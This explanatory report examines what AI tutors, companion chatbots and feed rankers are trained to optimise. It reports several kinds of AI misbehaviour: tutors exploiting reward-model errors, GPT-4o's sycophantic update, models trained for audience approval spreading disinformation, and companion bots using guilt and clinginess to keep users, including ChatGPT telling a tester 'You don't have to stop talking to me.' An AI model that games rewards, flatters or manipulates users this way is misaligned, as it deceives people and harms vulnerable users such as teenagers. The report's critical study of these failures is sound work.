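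The predicted chance that a student's next answer would be correct was 65% with the trained tutor, compared with 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with human tutors. The trained tutor's teaching ratings were close to GPT-4o's. But the model that predicted these answers also supplied the training score, so the tutor may partly have learned to exploit that model's errors. Scarlatos and colleagues say the lack of real students is the main limitation of their work.

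### Penalizing the tutor for telling

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations. Their tutor talked through a maths problem with a simulated student, played by a language model from Meta. The student then attempted the problem several times, and the tutor received

reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the teaching, otherwise 0)

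The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor had given away the solution or otherwise taught badly. Suppose the student solves 90% of attempts after hearing the solution and 60% after good hints. Without a penalty, telling earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6. With λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.4, so hinting wins. The experiments produced a similar shift:

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
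|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The simulated student retook the same problem with the conversation still in view, so if the tutor had given away the answer, the student only had to repeat it. The falling success rate therefore doesn't mean that the stricter tutors taught less. Two versions of LearnLM almost never gave away solutions and raised the success rate by 1.5 and 4.3 points in this test. In Eedi's classrooms, a supervised LearnLM did at least as well as human tutors. The versions and conditions differed, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat the simulated success rate as a measure of learning.

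Macina and colleagues changed the test to make it more like an exam. After the conversation, their simulated student attempts a new problem that needs the same method, and it can see its own words but not the tutor's. If p is the student's success rate on the new problem, the reward for an improvement is based on

gain = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

A tutor trained on the gain alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, even though doing so no longer raised the reward. The model already tended to give answers before training began, and the reward didn't discourage this because giving answers didn't reduce the gain. The researchers therefore changed the reward so that a conversation earns nothing unless everything the tutor says is correct and the tutor doesn't give away the solution.

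After training, the tutor asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often, although the reward did not explicitly include this. But training also removed "fading", in which a tutor gradually withdraws help and sets independent work. Each conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor was not rewarded for preparing the student to work without it later. A target measured only within a conversation can miss much of what a good teacher does, even when it measures learning.

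A developer who used the formula for gain to average results across real pupils would also need to be careful, because it gives more weight to the same improvement when a pupil starts with a higher score. An improvement of ten percentage points counts as 0.5 for a pupil who starts at 80% but only 0.125 for one who starts at 20%.

### Simulated students and real ones

Macina and colleagues chose a weak model as the student so that it would make real mistakes instead of pretending to be confused. But a language model's mistakes may not resemble the difficulty of the seventh-grader who didn't know what "isolate the variable" meant. The model also doesn't forget the lesson in the days afterward, so its success right after a conversation is weak evidence of what a child will retain.

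*StudentSim* (2026) tries to make the simulated student more realistic by training it on real records of chess players' mistakes. The tutor suggests what to think about, the simulated player revises its move, and a chess program scores the improvement. People rated the resulting tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. *PEARL* (2026) instead lets researchers set the simulated student's knowledge and ability to learn, and its tutor also did well in blind human evaluations. These ratings are useful evidence that the tutors explain things clearly, but the Harvard physics classes showed that a lesson can make a good impression and still teach less.

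Simulated students also tend to keep answering questions for longer than children do. The one in Macina and colleagues' experiments answers until the tutor stops or the conversation reaches 22 turns, whereas Eedi's supervisors often had to cut the questions short. A developer could let the simulated student give up, which would reduce the tutor's reward. That would make engagement a small part of the training target again, and if the reduction were too large, the tutor would again learn to ask easy questions.

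## Chatbots trained on conversation length and approval

Developers of chatbots that people talk to for company have relied on signals from the conversation itself, mainly whether users keep talking and whether they like the replies. These users want entertainment, comfort or distraction, so there is no equivalent of the exam results that the developer of an AI tutor can eventually check pupils' ratings against.

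### How Chai chose its chatbots' replies

The clearest published case is Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how Chai trained these bots to hold users' attention. Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made the model's replies bland.

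They then needed to separate engaging replies from dull ones. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from the app's logs. For each reply in a past conversation,

label = 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, otherwise 0

With K = 2, a conversation containing ten replies gives the first eight a label of 1 and the last two a label of 0. A second, much smaller language model learned from millions of these labels to estimate

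R(reply) = P(label = 1, given the reply and the recent conversation)

Whenever a user sends a message, the chatbot writes four candidate replies, and the app shows the one that the reward model scores highest. Users therefore see only replies picked for how likely they are to prompt another message, although the chatbot doesn't change. On average, the best of four candidates scores at the 80th percentile of all the replies the chatbot might have written, and the best of sixteen scores at the 94th.

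In an invented example, a user types at midnight that she ought to go to bed:

| Candidate reply | Predicted chance that she sends two more messages |
|---|---|
| Wishes her good night | 0.10 |
| Wishes her good night and asks when she has to get up | 0.35 |
| Tells her it will be lonely without her | 0.45 |
| Mentions a secret it has never told her | 0.70 |

The app would show her the secret. This can happen without anyone at the company writing or wanting such a line, as long as it is among the candidates and resembles lines that kept earlier users talking.

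The reward model's input also includes roughly the last 190 words of the conversation, so the model can score the same line differently for different people. If appeals to loneliness work only on lonely users, it can learn to favour those appeals only in conversations with them, much as the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to single out gameable users. Irvine and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

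### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai ran A/B tests comparing its plain chatbot with the same chatbot plus a reward model. A reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies made conversations about 50% longer. Each tenfold increase in labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a rival can't easily buy, since the users produce the labels by chatting.

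The paper's headline results are conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in retention. The largest single increase in conversation length reported in detail is 54%, so the 70% figure may combine two findings. The best reward model lengthened conversations by 51%, and choosing among sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened them by a further 14%, which together would make about 71%. Chai kept to four in its later tests because generating more candidates takes more computing and slows replies, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

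The retention figure comes from a separate 30-day experiment with new users, which compared three kinds of label:

| What the reward model learned to predict | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user goes on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the plain chatbot. If 10% of its users were still active after 30 days, about 13% of the third version's users would have been.

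The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two is probably real, but the one between the second and third may not be. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this pattern if some of the extra conversation was moreish rather than rewarding. Retention still rose in all three versions, so the longer conversations can't have put many people off.

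Users' ratings were a poor training signal in this setting. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, too little to distinguish from no effect.

### What Chai's label leaves out

All these results describe use of the app. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether users became less lonely, slept worse or saw more of their friends, and they don't compare users of different ages. They assume that people who talk longer are enjoying themselves. That assumption is reasonable for an adult making up a detective story with a chatbot, but much less so for a 14-year-old who has told it she wants to die.

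The label also marks the chatbot's last replies as failures, with a 0, whatever the user's reason for leaving. She may be bored, she may have calmed down, or the chatbot may have persuaded her to ring her sister. For someone in danger, the most useful reply may be one that sends her to a hospital, and the training would discourage that reply.

Using retention instead would remove some of this error, since a user who rang her sister might well come back another day. But retention would still count it as a success when someone returns every night because she has stopped seeing other people.

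### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trained a far more widely used chatbot partly on approval. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

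OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

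Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The model learns to prefer whichever has the higher weighted average:

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The two replies tie at a weight of 0.5. If the weight starts at 0.20 and three changes would each add 0.15, all three would pass if engineers tested each one alone. Together, they would raise the weight to 0.65 and make flattery the better strategy.

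OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem, and none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to launch. The A/B test was bound to be a weak check, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether they like it.

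In this account of its own mistake, the company says user feedback probably amplified the shift, but doesn't say how much of the change came from the ratings. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither post measures the update's effect on people. Still, the episode is good evidence that approval from real users can push a large commercial model in the direction that the experiments with simulated users had predicted.

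Competition may add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the versions the audiences preferred. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. In the social media task, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

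The 188.6% rise in disinformation is relative, so the absolute increase may be small. If 2% of the posts contained disinformation to begin with, the share would rise to just under 6%. The study also used other language models to simulate the audience, and they may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things. But El and Zou didn't simulate especially gullible users, so their result suggests that rewarding approval can make a model less honest with ordinary people too.

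### Goodbyes that prolong the conversation

A chatbot can be engaging without having been trained on engagement. Its designers may have given it a warm voice, a name and a memory for birthdays, or it may have picked up clingy behaviour from novels in its training data. Research on users mostly examines what chatbots do and how people respond, which doesn't reveal how developers trained the chatbots.

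For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered roughly two in five with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or acting as though they couldn't leave. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye.

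The increase is less dramatic if people normally send very little after saying goodbye. If one person in four would otherwise send one more message, 14 times as many is an average of 3.5 messages per person. People's reasons for staying matter more than the size of the increase. They said they stayed out of curiosity or because the reply annoyed them, not because they enjoyed the conversation. Chai's method would label a reply that provoked two angry messages a success, so the assumption that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves fails when a user has said she wants to stop.

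The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. This agrees with Chai's finding that the longest conversations didn't bring back the most users. A company that trained on retention would have some reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but less reason to avoid tactics that users don't notice.

Users seem to miss much of the manipulation in chatbot replies. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of replies in eleven situations. One reply in each pair contained a "dark pattern", which the researchers define as a manipulative or deceptive way of steering the user, whether or not anyone designed it. Participants readily objected to false authority, sexual role-play and prying questions. They often saw flattery, politeness and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour, particularly when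 they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A few recognized the manipulative reply but still preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

With 34 participants, the study can show that such reactions exist but not how common they are. Participants also compared two replies side by side, which makes a trick easier to notice than in a real conversation. If people miss flattery even then, their ratings will do little to train it out of a model.

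Shi and colleagues also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Warmth isn't an engagement target, so a developer could stop training on conversation length and ratings, train for warmth instead, and still produce a chatbot that is least reliable with vulnerable users, who most need the truth.

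### Heavy use and loneliness

Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media for families, found in 2025 that more than 70% of US teenagers were turning to chatbots for companionship, according to The Journal. The best-known trial of how such conversations affect people, published in 2025, included only adults. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 participants access to ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or unrestricted topics.

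Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less and depended on the chatbot more. However, the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use.

In the randomized comparison of voices, both the engaging and the neutral voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence. This advantage shrank among heavy users, and more so with the neutral voice. An engaging design may therefore help lonely people. To find out whether training on engagement harms them, a company would have to randomly assign people to chatbots with different training targets and measure their loneliness as well as their use. Chai's experiment assigned users this way, with thousands in each group, but it didn't measure loneliness, which a short questionnaire on day 30 would have done.

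### Character.AI and the claims in court

Most of what the public knows about harm to young users comes from lawsuits. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier case, in which a Belgian man reportedly killed himself after emotionally coercive exchanges with a chatbot. Newspapers at the time identified the app as Chai's. But they had only his widow's account and one set of messages, and nobody could tell from these whether the company's way of selecting replies had made a difference.

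Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google employees, became the main defendant. Its app lets users create chatbots or talk to existing ones, often modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, accusing the platform of giving their children sexual content or of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence.

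In April 2025, after testing several companion apps with experts from Stanford's medical school, Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use them (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). That autumn, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its bots and limited these users to creating stories and videos. Early in 2026, the company agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's.

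The parties settled those five cases, so no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to a death or whether the company's training had made them more dangerous. A character may declare its love for a teenager because a reward model scored such lines highly, because the user wrote the character that way, or because characters in fiction often talk like that. A new training target would address the first cause, while the other two would call for limits on what characters may say to a child.

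Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and the company said it would look for a buyer and close the platform if it failed to find one.

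In the same papers, the company described its user base as large and engaged, but that engagement evidently didn't bring in enough money to cover its costs. An extra minute on a feed earns advertising revenue at little cost, whereas every chatbot reply uses computing power that costs money. A chatbot company therefore has less financial reason to prolong free conversations than a social network has to prolong scrolling, unless those conversations lead to subscriptions or carry advertisements.

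OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued over the safety of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued in its answer that his chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). A court would have to look at the whole conversation, not just that count, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still say something dangerous in between, and Raine was evidently not acting on the referrals.

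In October 2026, eight American states also sued OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, and that OpenAI says its protections for young users are the best in the industry. The states' central claim is about how OpenAI described its product, so they could win without proving anything about how it trained the model.

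### ChatGPT for Teens

Two months before the states sued, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised reminders to take breaks, alerts to parents in some high-risk situations and a study mode that guides pupils through homework. It also said that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These measures limit how the chatbot behaves and what teenagers can do with it, but they don't by themselves change what OpenAI trains its models to achieve.

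Common Sense Media's research arm tested the product before and after the launch with more than 4,000 prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* rates it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Several protections did work. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, wouldn't give a minimum calorie count to a tester posing as a girl with an eating disorder, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a doctor. Psychiatrists who reviewed its crisis responses judged much of the content sound.

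ChatGPT did less well when the concern was a user's attachment to it. When testers wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave the same answer before and after the launch. When a tester mentioned a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, it reliably suggested telling a trusted adult, but it rarely did so when the attachment was to ChatGPT.

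The break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 test prompts, each time in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several conversations. The reminders apparently depend on the length of a single conversation, so a teenager who starts a new conversation every half hour could chat all night without seeing a reminder.

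The study mode had a similar gap. It often offered a button labelled "Show me the answer", and a pupil could leave the mode by deleting one word from her message. With study mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of tests and then completed the assignment in all of them, compared with about 80% before the launch. Teenagers with an essay due will presumably approve of having it done for them, so approval has the same problem here as in the tutoring trials.

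OpenAI disputes the results. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company says a parent's account and a teenager's must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. That delay could explain one of the most alarming findings, that more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts although the testers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute answers that some of those accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it doesn't say how many, which makes the test weaker evidence. The delay doesn't affect the findings on break reminders, homework or the way ChatGPT talks about its relationship with the user.

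The comparison between the two periods has weaknesses too. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the summer, and the testers didn't measure how closely their scores agreed. In answers to 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a referral, the share that named any helpline, professional or medical service fell from 77% to 74%, which could easily be chance. The share that named a crisis line fell further, from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. No real teenagers took part, so the assessment measures the chatbot's behavior, not its effects on teenagers. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI, though that would be more likely to make it lenient than harsh.

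These tests don't show whether OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations, but one incident shows how a vulnerable user's reactions could affect the training and release of its models. While a tester was playing a teenager who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. OpenAI has said that it considers such preferences when it decides whether to release a model, and its default settings allow it to train on teenagers' conversations. A user in the middle of a delusion may well prefer the reply that confirms it, and that preference would count in favour of the model more likely to confirm other users' delusions.

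The testers also noticed that the chatbot had almost stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 serious prompts contained a question, and 28% ended with one. Afterwards, 13% contained a question and 2% ended with one. The tests don't show why, but ending on a question is a common way to keep somebody talking, so a developer trying to make a chatbot less engaging might well remove them. Many of the lost questions were safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint or had taken any laxatives. Meanwhile, the chatbot still invited the tester with signs of psychosis to keep talking about what she was noticing. A safety check and an invitation to keep chatting can each add one message to a conversation, so a target based on length would score them the same, whether it rewards long conversations or short ones.

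## Replacing engagement with measures of benefit

A developer who wants to reward a safety check but not an invitation to keep chatting has to score each reply by what it does for the user. Companies that run feeds face the same problem with posts and videos. Some tutoring researchers already reward a chatbot for what the student can do afterwards, but feeds have no comparable test of benefit, so these companies have mostly asked users for their opinions or rated the content.

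### From a few answers to every post

A platform can ask a user about a particular post, as Facebook does with "Is this post worth your time?", but it can't ask often. If TikTok attached a question to one in every 10,000 videos, the median user, who watches about 90 a day, would see a question about every 111 days and might ignore it.

Platforms therefore predict the answers that they don't have:

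1. The platform shows the question with a small random sample of items.
2. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from the content, the user and past engagement.
3. The model estimates an answer for every item the feed might show, including for people who have never answered.
4. The ranking formula adds this estimate as another term with its own weight.

Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. If both follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would rank two random posts correctly only 56% of the time. The model is still useful when a feed has many posts to choose from. If it picked the ten posts with the highest predictions out of 500, users' actual answers about those ten would average almost half a standard deviation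 higher than their answers about the rest.

The predictions are better for some users and subjects than for others. Suppose 98% of viewers find a dieting video worth their time and 2% find it distressing. A model with few answers from the 2% will predict that they find it worth their time too, and more answers from the majority won't correct the mistake.

Wording also affects survey results. Several workshop participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Users also give mostly fours and fives on five-point scales, which may be why YouTube has offered choices as strong as "absolutely outstanding". A firm can also look for wording that suits it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.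 Such a question makes it easier for a firm to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

Using predicted survey answers to rank content can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

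*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 American adults, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

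Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed less (by 0.18). Those political tweets also expressed far more anger (by 0.75). Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking kept people on the service longer.

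The researchers then built a third feed for each user. They scored each of her roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. It also contained less political hostility, but mainly because users had rejected attacks on their own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to the other side greatly reduced those attacks, without showing users more from their own side.

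The third feed was exploratory, and it had the advantage of using people's actual answers, which no platform would have. If answers followed a bell curve, using them to pick the better half of a list would raise the average answer by about 0.8 standard deviations. Using predictions that correlate with the answers at 0.2 would raise it by only 0.16. But a platform could choose from far more posts, whereas the third feed drew on a small pool, half of which came from the engagement ranking.

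The study also did not test whether people were better off with the feed they had asked for, and a user with an eating disorder might not be.

### Quality scores and returning users

Platforms can also score the item itself, regardless of who sees it. Paid raters may judge how informative an article is, or a model trained on their ratings may estimate how likely a post is to be spam. The ranking formula then adds or subtracts points based on this score.

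In a test, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The most important terms penalized clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

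A typical one- or two-week launch test would have misled both companies. Long-run retention is therefore a better target than short-run engagement, and it appeals to firms because it is good for business. But it is hard to train on, since a firm needs many large, long experiments to find which ranking weights raise it. It also counts compulsive visits as a success.

Narrower measures may do more for vulnerable users. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but had great difficulty raising general well-being. Similarly, when Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change.

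A firm can also measure harm among the most exposed users instead of averaging across all users. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues on a YouTube recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users. Suppose 95 people see two harmful videos a week and five people see 60. Removing one video from everyone's week would lower the average by one, and so would removing 20 from each of the five, but only the second change does much for the people who see the most. The firm doesn't need to know who has a disorder to use this target, but it does need a reliable way to recognize harmful videos.

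### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known attempt at a better target still measured engagement. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. It had cited research suggesting that talking with friends online is better for people than passive scrolling, and Zuckerberg said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. In practice, the ranking gave more weight to predicted comments, reactions and shares.

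Facebook's new target rewarded family quarrels as well as news of a baby, because both can draw as many comments. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that Facebook's own researchers had found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. The documents are good evidence of what people inside the company believed, but they don't show how much angry content in the feed increased.

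The change did little for users by the company's own measures. In a 2018 test, it increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent changes and users who had gone without them for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations.

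That comparison could have missed some of the harm, because if publishers wrote angrier posts to suit the new ranking, people who still had the old one would have seen those posts too. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. It could have found the problem sooner by checking, for each topic, whether people were glad to have seen the posts that drew many comments.

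### Ranking for less hostility

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings meant to improve relations between political opponents. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension altered what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives that used language models to select posts. One alternative promoted compassion and reasoning while demoting insults and outrage. Another added articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

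| Outcome | Average effect of the five alternatives |
|---|---|
| Political hostility | −0.027 SD |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Well-being | None detected |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one, which was the measure of hostility, narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, there would have been a 40% chance of at least one result this unlikely even if the rankings had changed nothing, assuming the outcomes were independent. But all five alternative rankings reduced hostility, and an earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, so the effect is probably real.

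The ranking that added news had one of the largest effects on hostility, at 0.044 SD. Its designers had mainly wanted users to learn more about the news, but users didn't, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 SD. A firm that adopts a substitute for engagement therefore needs to measure more than the outcome it hopes to improve.

The increase in time on X is encouraging because it suggests that a platform can sometimes change its ranking for social reasons without losing engagement. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and creators had no reason to adapt to it. That is plausible, but Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that creators may adapt in ways nobody intended.

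### Finding out what a minority likes

A platform might also raise users' benefit without measuring it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* models a platform that shows two items at each visit. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a small fraction of users. At each visit, the user chooses whichever item is best for her that day, or neither. The platform measures engagement only by whether she chose one.

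With two popular items on offer, she chooses one on 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, a typical user chooses something on only 76%. When p is small enough, a platform that maximizes engagement will therefore never show niche items, and it will never discover who loves them. The paper proposes an algorithm called PEAR, short for Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations:

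1. Assume at first that the user has probability p of loving niche items, and show her one item of each type.
2. Raise the probability each time she chooses the niche item, and lower it each time she doesn't.
3. Continue with one of each while the probability is at least p. If it falls below p, show only popular items.

Users who dislike niche items choose one only 9% of the time, so PEAR usually stops offering them niche items after a single visit. If the platform values each visit at 99% of the previous one, PEAR lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' average benefit by 53%.

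The size of that gain comes from the model's assumption that niche items have an average value of zero, so the fewer people love them, the more each of those people must gain. If p is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to each fan, compared with 1 for a popular item, while almost everybody else ends up very slightly worse off. In the model, the platform also knows these values in advance. In simulations without that knowledge, a simpler rule also raised benefit with little loss when fans were rare. That rule shows the user both types of item for a while and then follows the user's choices.

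For vulnerable users, the main difficulty is that all users in the model choose what is best for them. PEAR could help a teenager whose unusual hobby nobody nearby shares. But if the niche item were an extreme dieting video, PEAR would show it to everyone and keep showing it to those who chose it, and this would count as a large benefit in the model. The paper leaves the study of users with inconsistent preferences to future research.

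### Fit to the child

Researchers usually judge a recommender by how well it predicts what users like. Ungruh (2025), in *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?*, argues that recommenders used by children should also be judged by whether they avoid recommending things that harm those children.

Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, found that a system can predict what users like well and still recommend unsuitable items. They ran eight common recommendation methods on users' ratings of films and anime, producing 25 recommendations for each person. On the usual accuracy score, the methods did almost as well for children as for adults. But depending on the method, 42–45% of the films and 32–48% of the anime recommended to under-18s were rated R or higher.

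Children's own choices explain only part of this, because about 38% of the films they had liked were in that category. One method, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked, also gave at least one R-rated title to each of 174 young anime fans who had none in their history. On average, R-rated titles made up 26% of their lists.

These percentages measure suitability only roughly. A film may be rated R for swearing that would hardly trouble a 16-year-old, and an unrated dieting video could do a child real harm. The film data included only 222 children, and the researchers tested the methods on stored ratings, not on a live service with age filters. The study is still good evidence that an accuracy score can fail to reveal unsuitable recommendations.

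A filter would not be enough to solve it. Ungruh describes a study of song lyrics that found something potentially unsuitable for certain children in almost every song, so a strict filter would leave very little. What suits a child depends on her age, culture and experience. Ungruh plans to build recommenders that weigh suitability against preference, which a developer could do with a score such as

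score = predicted liking − λ × predicted harm

Suppose a system scores films for a child by taking the predicted chance that she will enjoy each one and subtracting λ times the risk that it will upset her. One film has a 0.9 chance of enjoyment and a 0.8 risk, while another has a 0.7 chance and a 0.1 risk. At λ = 0.5, the safer film scores higher, 0.65 to 0.50. At λ = 0.2, the riskier film scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. Someone has to choose λ and decide what counts as harm.

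### Who answers for a child

A child knows best whether a video frightened her or a message was unwelcome, but she is a poor judge of what she is missing. Even Harvard students misjudged which physics class had taught them more, so a nine-year-old is unlikely to be able to tell whether an app is improving her reading.

Parents see whether a child sleeps and how she behaves when someone takes her phone away, but they see less of what is on the phone. In the Australian regulator's survey, a third of parents didn't know that their child had recently used social media. Parents' wishes can also conflict with the child's interests. A system trained to satisfy parents might keep an isolated gay teenager away from the only people she can talk to.

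A teacher can test what a pupil has learned but knows little about how she spends her nights. A clinician knows which kinds of content tend to worsen an eating disorder but has probably never met that pupil. Companies can consult such experts, and OpenAI set up a council on well-being in October 2025 to advise it on healthy use of AI at every age, but a company with an advisory council still makes the decision itself.

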